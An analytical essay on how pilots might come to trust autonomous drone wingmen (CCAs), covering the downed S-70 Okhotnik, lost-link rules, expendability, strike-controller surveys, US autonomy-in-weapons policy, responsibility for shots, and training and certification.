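In October 2024 a crewed jet appears to have shot down the Russian combat drone flying with it near Kostyantynivka, in eastern Ukraine. People there saw an object speed from one vapour trail to another, followed by an orange flash. The wreckage was an S-70 Okhotnik, which weighs more than 20 tonnes and is meant to work with the crewed Su-57 fighter, according to BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*.

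When the first reports appeared, neither government had confirmed what happened. Analysts told the BBC that the Russians had probably lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. The usual assumption is that the fighter destroyed it to keep it out of enemy hands. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, writes that Russian news channels quoted unnamed defence officials who blamed the loss on a malfunction during a test flight. Photographs of munitions in the wreckage make a test flight less likely. Jennings also cautions that the video does not establish that the crewed jet was an Su-57. An S-70 was certainly lost, and Russian forces very probably shot it down, but jamming is only one possible reason.

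The incident shows how a wingman can become a burden. The drone and its escort were flying into airspace that Ukrainian air defences covered, so the crewed jet took a risk to deal with the drone. Ukraine still got the wreckage, including what looked like part of a glide bomb. The incident is poor evidence for fears of a robot turning on its pilot, because there is no sign that the drone attacked the fighter.

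Designers of a CCA have to decide in advance what it will do when it loses contact, and each obvious rule has a drawback:

| Rule for a lost link | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the last order | The mission continues | The order may be out of date |
| Return to the leader | She gets her cover back | It may lead an enemy to her, and she must avoid a jet she cannot talk to |
| Fly home | Nobody has to chase it | The enemy can remove a wingman with a jammer |
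| Stay and defend, but hold fire | It can still draw missiles | It cannot stop the attacker |

A human wingman faces the same choice but is better equipped to make it. He knows what the leader was trying to achieve, and the two have usually discussed the situation before the flight. He can also fly alongside and signal by hand or by rocking his wings. If the leader is in danger, he can shoot without asking.

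Letting a CCA shoot without asking would restore that protection, but the CCA might then fire without knowing where friendly aircraft are. The link that carries the leader's approval may also carry their positions, so an enemy who jams it could cut off both. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was partly in this situation. FlightGlobal reported that vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so its newly trained operators had to run it in autonomous mode. They could still query the Tornado directly, but it could not answer.

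A safer compromise would let a CCA that has lost contact warn, jam, release flares and put itself in the way of an attack, but not fire. This approach would depend heavily on the CCA being expendable.

### The case for an expendable wingman

The human contract excuses a wingman from a supporting role that would kill him. The case for an attritable jet as the better protector is that it needs no such exception, because nobody dies if it is lost. A CCA can fly between its leader and a missile, switch on a radar that gives away its position, or go first into defended airspace. So, for any given danger, the pilot should be safer beside an aircraft that her commanders are willing to lose.

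The argument is right about the human wingman's limits, and air forces could act on it. Hayhurst and colleagues expect CCAs to protect crewed aircraft by giving Chinese air defences more targets than they can handle. The Navy has considered "consumable" drone wingmen that would be used as one-way attack weapons or as targets at the end of short service lives.

But a wingman can be sacrificed only once, and the pilot may need it again. Suppose that an attack kills a lone pilot 30% of the time. A CCA that supports her and survives cuts this to 15%, and one that takes the missile for her cuts it to 5%. Her chance of surviving two attacks in one mission then depends on when she uses it up:

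| What happens to the CCA | Chance that the pilot survives both attacks |
|---|---|
| Lost protecting her in the first attack | 67% |
| Supports her in both attacks and survives | 72% |
| Supports her in the first, lost in the second | 81% |
| She has two, and loses one in each attack | 90% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Giving up the only CCA at the first attack is the worst of the four plans, because the pilot then meets the second attack alone. With these figures, it makes sense only if the chance of another attack is below about 41%. The last row shows why planners want several CCAs for each fighter, although a pilot with more wingmen has more to supervise.

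Commanders also have a limited supply of CCAs. If an air force lost one a day, it would use up a year's output from Anduril's Ohio line, at its planned capacity, in five months. A squadron told in peacetime to treat its CCAs as expendable might be ordered in the third week of a war to bring them home.

A CCA may also be too far away to guard the pilot. Its expendability is a reason to keep it beside her, but an even better reason to send it somewhere she should not go. Moscioni expects CCAs to carry early-warning sensors, radar, jammers and extra weapons, and much of that work is best done well ahead of the pilot. The Russian defence ministry has similarly described the S-70 as flying ahead of the Su-57 and feeding it information. A CCA that destroys a missile battery far ahead may save the pilot's life, and this could easily prevent more deaths than guarding her tail would. But she needs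 to know before take-off that she will have to watch for threats herself.

A CCA can also endanger the mission by giving away a formation that is trying to hide, either by transmitting or by being easier to see on radar. The aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi judged from photographs of the S-70's wreckage that its round engine nozzle and many rivets would make it fairly visible. If a wingman like that stays close to a stealthier fighter, an enemy who detects the wingman knows where to look for the fighter. Keeping the wingman further away reduces this risk but makes it less able to protect the pilot.

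The worst case is that a CCA shoots at the wrong aircraft. If it mistakes an ally for an attacker, it can kill the people the mission was meant to support, whereas sacrificing a CCA costs only money. Such a mistake may also lead commanders to ground every CCA with the same software. An expendable aircraft is still the better protector, but only when it is close by, the threat is clear, and the pilot either has another one or is nearly home.

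### What strike controllers wanted overhead

In 2014 and early 2015, the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald asked soldiers who call in air strikes about uncrewed aircraft. Many saw the empty cockpit as a drawback, although it is an advantage in the sacrifice argument. These soldiers had already worked with uncrewed aircraft, and they depend on aircraft for protection much as a leader depends on a wingman.

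The survey covered joint terminal attack controllers, who direct strikes near friendly troops, and joint fires observers, who help them find targets. *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016) reports about 500 surveys and interviews across the four services, while a later article reports about 450 people. Respondents chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in scenarios that varied the risk to the aircrew, the troops on the ground, the mission and civilians, and they could write in their reasons.

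Most respondents preferred a pilot in the cockpit. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) quotes the original article as reporting that 63% chose a crewed aircraft when both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk. Almost 90% did when the enemy was close and friendly fire was a serious danger. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10, a slow, heavily armed jet built to support ground troops, than ten remotely piloted ones. Their preference counts against the idea that numbers can make up for the lack of a pilot on board, though the question invited loyalty to a famous aircraft.

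Their reasons were mostly about the pilot. They wanted a "warm fuzzy", the confidence that came from talking to a pilot with "skin in the game", who flew low enough to be in danger too. They also wanted someone whose main job was to support them. More than 100 respondents volunteered the name of an aircraft. Of these, 48% named the A-10 and 13% the AC-130 gunship, which both specialize in ground support, while 9% named the F-16.

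Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, separated confidence, the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can do the mission, from trust, the willingness to use one. Psychologists would usually call the first trust and the second an intention to rely. Macdonald and Schneider could not determine how much confidence people needed before they were willing to use an uncrewed aircraft. They also found no statistically significant effect of experience. On average, 20% of the strikes a respondent had controlled involved uncrewed aircraft, and respondents above that average were only slightly more supportive of them (p = .308). Support roughly doubled among those who had more personal contact with drone crews (p = .1146). These results leave open whether experience builds trust, since a sample with so few supporters of uncrewed aircraft could easily miss a real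 effect.

The survey drew sharp replies from people who had flown or directed drones. Anderson and colleagues, most of whom had flown or commanded Predators, Reapers or the Army's version, objected that fires observers are not qualified to control strikes and that the researchers found respondents partly by asking earlier ones for names. With a random sample of 450, the margin of error on the 63% would be about four and a half points, but that calculation doesn't apply to people recruited through acquaintances, who tend to share opinions.

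Anderson and colleagues also pointed to what controllers did in Sirte, Libya, where more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", near enough to put friendly troops at serious risk. Some were within 25 metres of them. Controllers asked for these strikes because a Reaper could watch a street for hours and fire a small missile where a fighter's bomb would have killed the troops it was protecting. These requests are strong evidence that controllers would rely on an uncrewed aircraft when it suited the job. They do not show that controllers would have chosen it over a crewed aircraft with the same missile, which is closer to the survey's question. The drones flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the region but launched less than a tenth of its strikes, which could reflect either a preference for crewed strikes or the Reaper's small load.

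The dispute over friendly fire is just as hard to settle. Askonas and Howard report one documented case of an uncrewed aircraft hitting American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft, though they concede that crewed aircraft were more numerous. If drones launched about 7% of strikes throughout, and there were 25 cases in all, we would expect one or two to involve drones if the risk per strike were equal. The single reported case is therefore little evidence that drones were safer and no evidence that they were more dangerous.

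Askonas and Howard's best point is that a remote crew has no need to fear for itself, so it can stay when a pilot might leave. One controller had complained that frightened aircrew don't come, so by the controllers' own reasoning this should count in the remote crew's favour. The controllers may have wanted a pilot who shared the danger because that would prove the pilot cared what happened to them.

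A CCA would give them less of this than a Reaper does. Anderson and colleagues stress that a controller who calls a Reaper is talking to a person sitting somewhere else. A fighter pilot with a CCA talks to software, so the survey cannot predict how pilots will feel about CCAs. But one of the reasons the controllers gave also applies to CCAs. Several objected less to the aircraft than to crews with too many other jobs, and one said that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform". A CCA has nobody in the seat, so the pilot leading it would have to rely on its orders for the same assurance. Those orders could give her that assurance if they keep the aircraft with her for the whole mission, but she would have much less if someone else can send it away.

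## Doctrine, responsibility and training

A pilot can count on a CCA to stay with her only if its orders require it to. American officers and analysts have proposed several ways for the services to earn pilots' trust in the aircraft. Most of these proposals would treat it much as the services already treat people, with experienced pilots shaping its behaviour, squadrons flying with it often, and someone qualifying it before it joins them. These measures would probably make pilots more willing to rely on a CCA, but some would do much more than others to help them judge when they should.

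### Letting pilots shape the wingman

Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, thought in 2022 that the Air Force was neglecting half of the problem. Engineers were teaching the aircraft to fly, sense and manoeuvre without people, and had done little on how it would work with them. Penney (2022), in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming*, argued that nobody could add this later, because the teaming software interacts with every other part of the aircraft's "brain". She recommended that the Air Force:

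- build mixed teams around the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines, modelled on proven human formations
- involve combat pilots in development, and give them tools to plan, rehearse and debrief missions with CCAs
- let pilots check during a mission whether a CCA is working properly and understands the battle
- guarantee the pilot's control, partly through "comm-out" contracts that settle what a CCA does when the radio fails
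- keep the workload manageable, with the CCA's controls built into the fighter's own software

Losey (2022) reported in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* that Penney thought pilots might not fully trust CCAs unless the Air Force acted soon.

The Air Force has since followed Penney's advice on involving pilots, but not all of the rest. In February 2026, officers were still describing pilots commanding CCAs by tablet, which Penney wanted to avoid. The comm-out contract, under which CCAs would continue their missions after the enemy cuts the link, also conflicts with the rule that a person must approve each shot.

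Ted Conklin of Raytheon, writing in Defense News, claimed that pilots are more willing to trust software if they have been involved from the start. The Auto-GCAS test pilots fit his claim, since they helped develop that system and trusted it. But people also tend to defend what they helped make, and most pilots who fly with CCAs will have had no part in the design. The better reason to involve pilots is that they can improve the aircraft. For example, a pilot would object at once to a wingman that crosses behind its leader's tail at a bad moment, while an engineer may see nothing wrong with it.

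Asking pilots once what they want is not enough, because their preferences change. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's purchases of fighters, said in *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of an Air & Space Forces Association panel, that the first pilots to try the CCA controls wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. After watching the software succeed hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it short orders, like plays in American football.

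Helfrich took pilots' requests for less information as a sign of trust. They may have reflected well-founded trust or complacency, and he gave no figures that would distinguish the two. Researchers could test this by planting an error in a later session and checking whether those pilots still caught it.

Conklin also thought that the first CCAs should use fixed, well-defined rules, because testers could certify such rules sooner than software that learns. His company, now RTX, owns one of the suppliers of mission autonomy, so he was not a neutral judge. He is probably right that a pilot could learn such a wingman's behavior more quickly, though an enemy could learn it too.

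### Flying with it

Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, the Navy tactics instructor, told TWZ that aviators need to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones. He said the wings on a naval aviator's chest show that she has come through an established training system and will behave as others expect. He wants pilots to gain the same confidence in drones partly by flying with real ones. He compared this to missile training, in which Navy crews fire a live missile at a target drone so that they have done it before they have to in combat.

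Equal trust is the right aim only if the drone is as good as a human wingman. If a CCA holds its assigned airspace better than a human wingman but identifies aircraft worse, a pilot with well-calibrated trust would rely on it more than on a human for the first task and less for the second. Jbeily was probably setting a condition for taking a drone into combat at all, and that position is easier to defend.

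His case for live flight is less obvious because he also expects that pilots may never see their CCAs, and a symbol on a display looks the same whether it comes from a real jet or a simulator. But live flight adds real weather, radios that drop out and sensors that pick up clutter. Helfrich said that both companies' mission autonomy had behaved in the air as it had in simulation, although engineers were still learning to allow for wind.

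Each pilot would learn little from live flying about how often the aircraft fails. If a CCA made a serious error on 5% of missions and each pilot flew 20 missions with it, about 36% of the pilots would see no error and about 8% would see three or more. They would form very different opinions of the same aircraft from their own experience. A squadron of 30 pilots that pooled its 600 missions could estimate the error rate at between about 3% and 7%. So a squadron that wants its pilots' trust to match the aircraft's reliability should brief them on everyone's flights, including the bad ones.

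### Wings for software

An article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, starts from the trust that naval aviators already have in each other and in their aircraft. They trust each other because each has passed long, well-documented training. They trust their aircraft because it passes its built-in tests and because they trust the plane captain, the sailor responsible for that jet on the ground, who has checked it and signed for it.

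The article proposes extending both habits to autonomous wingmen. The Navy would certify each combination of software, aircraft and mission separately, just as F/A-18 training does not qualify a pilot to fly a P-8 patrol aircraft. A robotics specialist would do the preflight checks and answer the pilot's questions. Other specialists would correct the software, interpret its decisions and approve new versions before squadrons used them. Students would meet autonomous aircraft early, perhaps by learning to fly in formation with one on a steady, preset course.

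A preflight signature is good evidence that a sensor works and that the right software is aboard. It is little evidence of the software's judgement, because a flaw in how the software classifies aircraft would be present on every flight and pass every preflight check. Certification is meant to cover judgement. It works for people because a pilot who learns a new tactic keeps the rest of her skills, but a software update that improves one behaviour can make another worse.

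Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, told the AFA panel that the Air Force, like Shield AI, hopes for overnight updates. In February 2026 a YFQ-44A switched from one company's mission autonomy program to another's mid-flight. If the Air Force had two types of aircraft, two mission autonomy programs and six kinds of mission, the *Proceedings* rule would require 24 certificates, and an update to one program would cancel 12 of them. Showing a failure rate below about 1% for each of those 12 would take some 3,600 trials in total, all without a failure.

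Testers could run most of these tests in simulation overnight. They could also certify the aircraft's simple limits, such as its minimum distance from its leader, separately from the learned software, so that those certificates would stay valid after a software update. Pilots would then have a short list of limits they could rely on in every software version.

Starting with students has a risk. A student who sees an autonomous aircraft fly a preset circuit perfectly learns only that it can do that. The hope in the article is that students will carry their trust forward in their careers, but they might extend it to an aircraft with a much harder task.

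### Pilots as parents

Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates and found that the pilots saw themselves as something like parents of a developing machine. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might still trust it after an unethical act. Once they felt that it had matured, they would probably lose trust in it after the same act.

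To trust the machine again, the pilots would want to understand how it had reached its decision, and they worried that they might not be able to. They would also expect some sign that it was improving or had plans to improve. Lopez and colleagues noticed a tension in these answers, because the pilots imagined a machine too childlike to bear moral blame but also too complex to understand.

The pilots in these semi-structured interviews mostly had to imagine the teammates they were discussing, so the interviews are better evidence of how pilots think than of what they would do. But the attitude has appeared in practice too. Jensen told the AFA panel that his unit treats mission autonomy much like a student pilot, first checking that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, then giving it harder tasks.

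It makes sense to be patient with students because they learn from their mistakes, but a CCA repeats a mistake until engineers change its software. A pilot who excuses an attack on the wrong target as immaturity may keep relying on an aircraft that will repeat it in the same circumstances. It is also unclear when a CCA should stop being considered immature. The Air Force will declare it ready for combat on a particular date, but each large update could make it unproven again in some respect.

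Other experiments suggest that an apology from the machine would not help much. In *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave 40 two-person teams an autonomous teammate that acted ethically or unethically on each of three missions and then apologised or denied it. In focus groups after a similar task, described in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, neither apologies nor denials repaired the damage from unethical acts, although people thought they could still trust the machine to do its tasks. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, where a person secretly played the AI, unethical acts affected nearly every measure of trust.

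The focus groups' distinction makes sense for pilots. A CCA that fires at a forbidden target may still be excellent at jamming radars. An apology should not restore trust in its targeting, because it does not affect the next shot. A description of the fault, the correction and the results of retesting would be a much better reason to trust the targeting again.

### Who answers for a shot

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The original version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

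The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. According to a summary of the directive, it also sets rules for testing and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon begins to behave in unintended ways. Weapons above a certain level of autonomy need an additional review. Some Pentagon leaders had mistaken this review for an effective ban, according to Lawfare, and the 2023 revision was meant to clear up that confusion. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told reporters that it was not a major policy change (Breaking Defense, 2023).

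The directive's word "appropriate" could cover very different kinds of human control. A pilot who approves each shot clearly exercises judgment, and one who tells a CCA to fire at anything that crosses a line also does, but some minutes earlier and with less information. The Air Force's stated policy for CCAs is stricter than the directive because it requires a human operator to decide on every weapon release.

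A CCA may choose its track, point its sensors and keep clear of other aircraft without the pilot's consent, but it may launch a weapon only after a person has approved it. The Air Force's public statements are much less clear about actions that involve no missile, such as jamming an enemy radar. A pilot trying to stay hidden might object more strongly to jamming than to a shot.

The limit on firing may be mostly a matter of policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If CCAs are like this, a commander could change what the wingman does without modifying the aircraft. Pilots who had trained with a CCA that asked before firing would know how good its requests were, but they would know less about how it behaved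 without a human approving its shots.

Policy is changing while the aircraft are in production. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules.

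In April the armed forces revised their joint doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, and the new version goes further. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, quotes the doctrine as predicting systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says it accepts that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The passage is in a chapter about the future and does not change the rule for CCAs, but it makes the rule look less permanent.

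The directive makes people responsible for how they use these weapons, and anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Suppose Eagle One approves a CCA's shot at a contact that is labelled hostile but turns out to be an ally. She operated the weapon, her commander sent it, engineers wrote the software that chose the label, and officials accepted that version for combat. If she ignored a warning on her display, much of the blame is hers. If she had ten seconds and no means of checking the label, the people who tested and accepted the software are far more responsible. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed their rules, and the investigation found fault with those rules.

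CCAs will make it harder to establish who did what. Jensen expects an aircraft to pass between operators during a mission, and perhaps dozens of people to interact with it in a day. One pilot might order a CCA to hunt for radars, and another might approve the shot half an hour later without knowing what the first had told it. Investigators would need a record of who held authority at each moment and what that person could see. The pilots that Lopez and colleagues interviewed would feel responsible for their machine's behaviour in any case, which might lead a pilot to accept blame for a decision she had no real chance to stop.

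### The doctrine so far

Doctrine is a service's authoritative guidance on how to fight. The LeMay Center in Alabama is responsible for Air Force doctrine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026). As of June 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Recently Published Doctrine* list on the center's website included an April 2025 note on artificial intelligence but no publication on CCAs.

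Pilots have no published contract for flying with a CCA like the one in the manuals for human wingmen, so each early group will have to work one out for itself. The gap is understandable for an aircraft that has not entered service, and doctrine written too early might entrench bad habits. In February, Jensen described his unit's ideas as sketches on a whiteboard that it still had to prove.

Avi-Go's *US Air Force Urged to Develop Agent-Specific Manuals* reports that a test pilot who flew in the CCA trials wants a new kind of manual to fill part of this gap. The manual would cover how to supervise an autonomous agent, whichever aircraft carried it. During a test, he had noticed his role change from pilot to supervisor. Jensen seems to see less need for a manual. When someone asked whether his unit needed a guidebook and syllabus for the tablet, the response was that nobody has a manual for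 a smartphone.

They may not really disagree, since Jensen was talking about the controls. A tablet can be as easy to use as a phone while the aircraft it controls remains hard to predict. The manual would be most useful for explaining what the screen cannot show, such as how the software interprets an order to patrol "north", what it does when it loses the link, and in which conditions testers have seen it fail.

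It is also uncertain who will write the rules. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous systems across the armed forces (*Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Korea Times, 2026). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December the command's planners had an internal memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the command takes charge of CCA tactics, it could spread lessons between services faster, but it would also put another headquarters between the squadrons and the people who write the rules.

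### Teammate or weapon

The US military has long described its goal as intelligent machines that are trusted partners of human operators, a vision that CSET's *Trusted Partners* examines. Thinking of a CCA as a teammate is useful because it makes designers ask what the aircraft should tell its leader, when it should interrupt her and how the two should swap roles. Penney's advice to copy human formations comes from this thinking and would leave pilots with less to learn. A pilot who regards a CCA as a gadget might also hesitate when it tells her to break left.

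*Responsible (use of) AI* (Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory, warns that applying concepts of human ethics to AI may cause serious problems. A human wingman may hold his fire near a friendly aircraft out of conscience as well as training, and his leader can expect his conscience to guide him in situations that his training never covered. A CCA that holds its fire is following its software, so a leader who credits it with a conscience will overtrust it in situations that nobody tested.

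The idea of a teammate also implies a common purpose. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, notes that most research on trust in teams, AI and automation assumes a shared goal. But a CCA's goal is whatever its current orders specify, and a commander may have ordered it to save its missiles for a target he considers more important than its leader's safety.

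Calling the aircraft a weapon encourages better questions about its limits. Pilots learn the range and angles within which a missile works rather than asking whether it is loyal, and they expect testers to have measured those limits. The label also keeps responsibility with people and makes it easier to send the aircraft to its destruction. But it does not prevent overtrust. Researchers have blamed Patriot crews for deferring to the system too readily, even though it was plainly a weapon.

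A missile does not have to coordinate with a pilot for three hours, as an autonomous wingman might. The most workable approach is probably to use the language of teams when designing how pilot and aircraft communicate, and the standards of weapons testing when deciding how far to rely on the aircraft. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, would move further from the human model. He warned the AFA panel against picturing an ordinary fighter formation with CCAs in three of the four places, because he expects them to move between leaders much more freely than human wingmen do.

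No published experiment appears to have tested whether pilots rely on a CCA differently when it is called a teammate rather than a weapon. Researchers could easily test this by briefing two groups of pilots with different labels, giving both the same simulated aircraft with the same faults, and counting how many faults each group caught. The effect may be small, since the pilots who supervised "Snakes" and "Lions" paid little attention to the names.

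### Where pilots practise

The Experimental Operations Unit, which flew the YFQ-44As at Creech, works from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Jensen, its commander, flew the MQ-9 Reaper and began the work with an F-35 pilot. The unit works with the test pilots and companies from the prototype stage, whereas operational squadrons usually don't have much say in a new aircraft until after development and testing. It talks to the software vendors almost daily. It also works with instructors from the Air Force's weapons school and with the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron, which helped to run the F-22 demonstrations. The officers expect to field the aircraft in what they call autonomous fighter squadrons, which don't need to share bases with crewed jets.

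Jensen also wants to bring CCAs into large exercises such as Red Flag, which would test the trust of people who do not command them. He gave the example of a strike with 150 aircraft, in which every pilot has to trust the autonomous ones to stay in their assigned block of airspace. This is one of the easiest kinds of trust to check, because radar can record every time an aircraft leaves its block, and an exercise could give pilots the count.

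Cadets and researchers at the Air Force Academy built an early simulator for this sort of work. *Autonomous Flight Testbed (AFT)* (Holec, Hockensmith and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated F-35 whose pilot commands three autonomous F-16s against surface-to-air missile sites. In the easier scenario, the pilot can attack the three sites herself, send the F-16s, or do both. The harder one adds a fourth site and two enemy aircraft, so she must use the F-16s to succeed.

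Six cadets with 0 to 17 hours of flying experience tried an early version of the easier scenario. They found too many targets in each area and had trouble choosing between them, so the team revised the controls and instructions. The trial improved the simulator but did not measure trust. The easier scenario is better for measuring trust, because when a pilot gives the F-16s a job she could do herself, it is some evidence that she trusts them. In the harder scenario she has to use them whether she trusts them or not. Holec and colleagues acknowledged that the simulator did not reproduce the stress of combat.

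When Helfrich asked the two other officers on the AFA panel how pilots come to trust a CCA, both said it comes from repeatedly seeing the aircraft do what they expect, which Epperson called "sets and reps". Repetition builds accurate trust if the repetitions are varied and some of them go wrong. Suppose a pilot watches a CCA succeed 300 times in a simulator with only ten scenarios, each shown 30 times. If the software does the same thing every time, she has seen only ten separate trials, and by the formula for clean records it could still fail in about a quarter of the situations she might meet. She would probably feel as confident as if all 300 had been different.

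Instructors could test whether pilots have learned to judge a CCA or have only become familiar with it by making its software worse in some sessions without telling them. Pilots who rely on it just as much in those sessions have not learned to judge it. Pilots would also need to hear soon after each decision whether they were right, as the French aircrew did in the short course that halved their errors.

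Much of that feedback will have to come from the debriefing. Jensen said that engineers currently search through code to explain what the software did, which would not work in a squadron. His unit is working with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, on a method closer to a debriefing between people, in which a leader asks her wingman why he turned and keeps asking until she finds the cause. He would like to be able to ask a large language model that could explain what the aircraft did and why.

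Such a program would give the pilots in the interviews the explanations they wanted, but a fluent explanation can be wrong. A model's explanation might be that the CCA turned away because it had lost track of the enemy, when it had misread the order. Engineers could check by rerunning the fight in simulation with the track restored. If the CCA still turned away, the explanation was false. A squadron that did this regularly would learn how far to trust the explanations as well as the aircraft.
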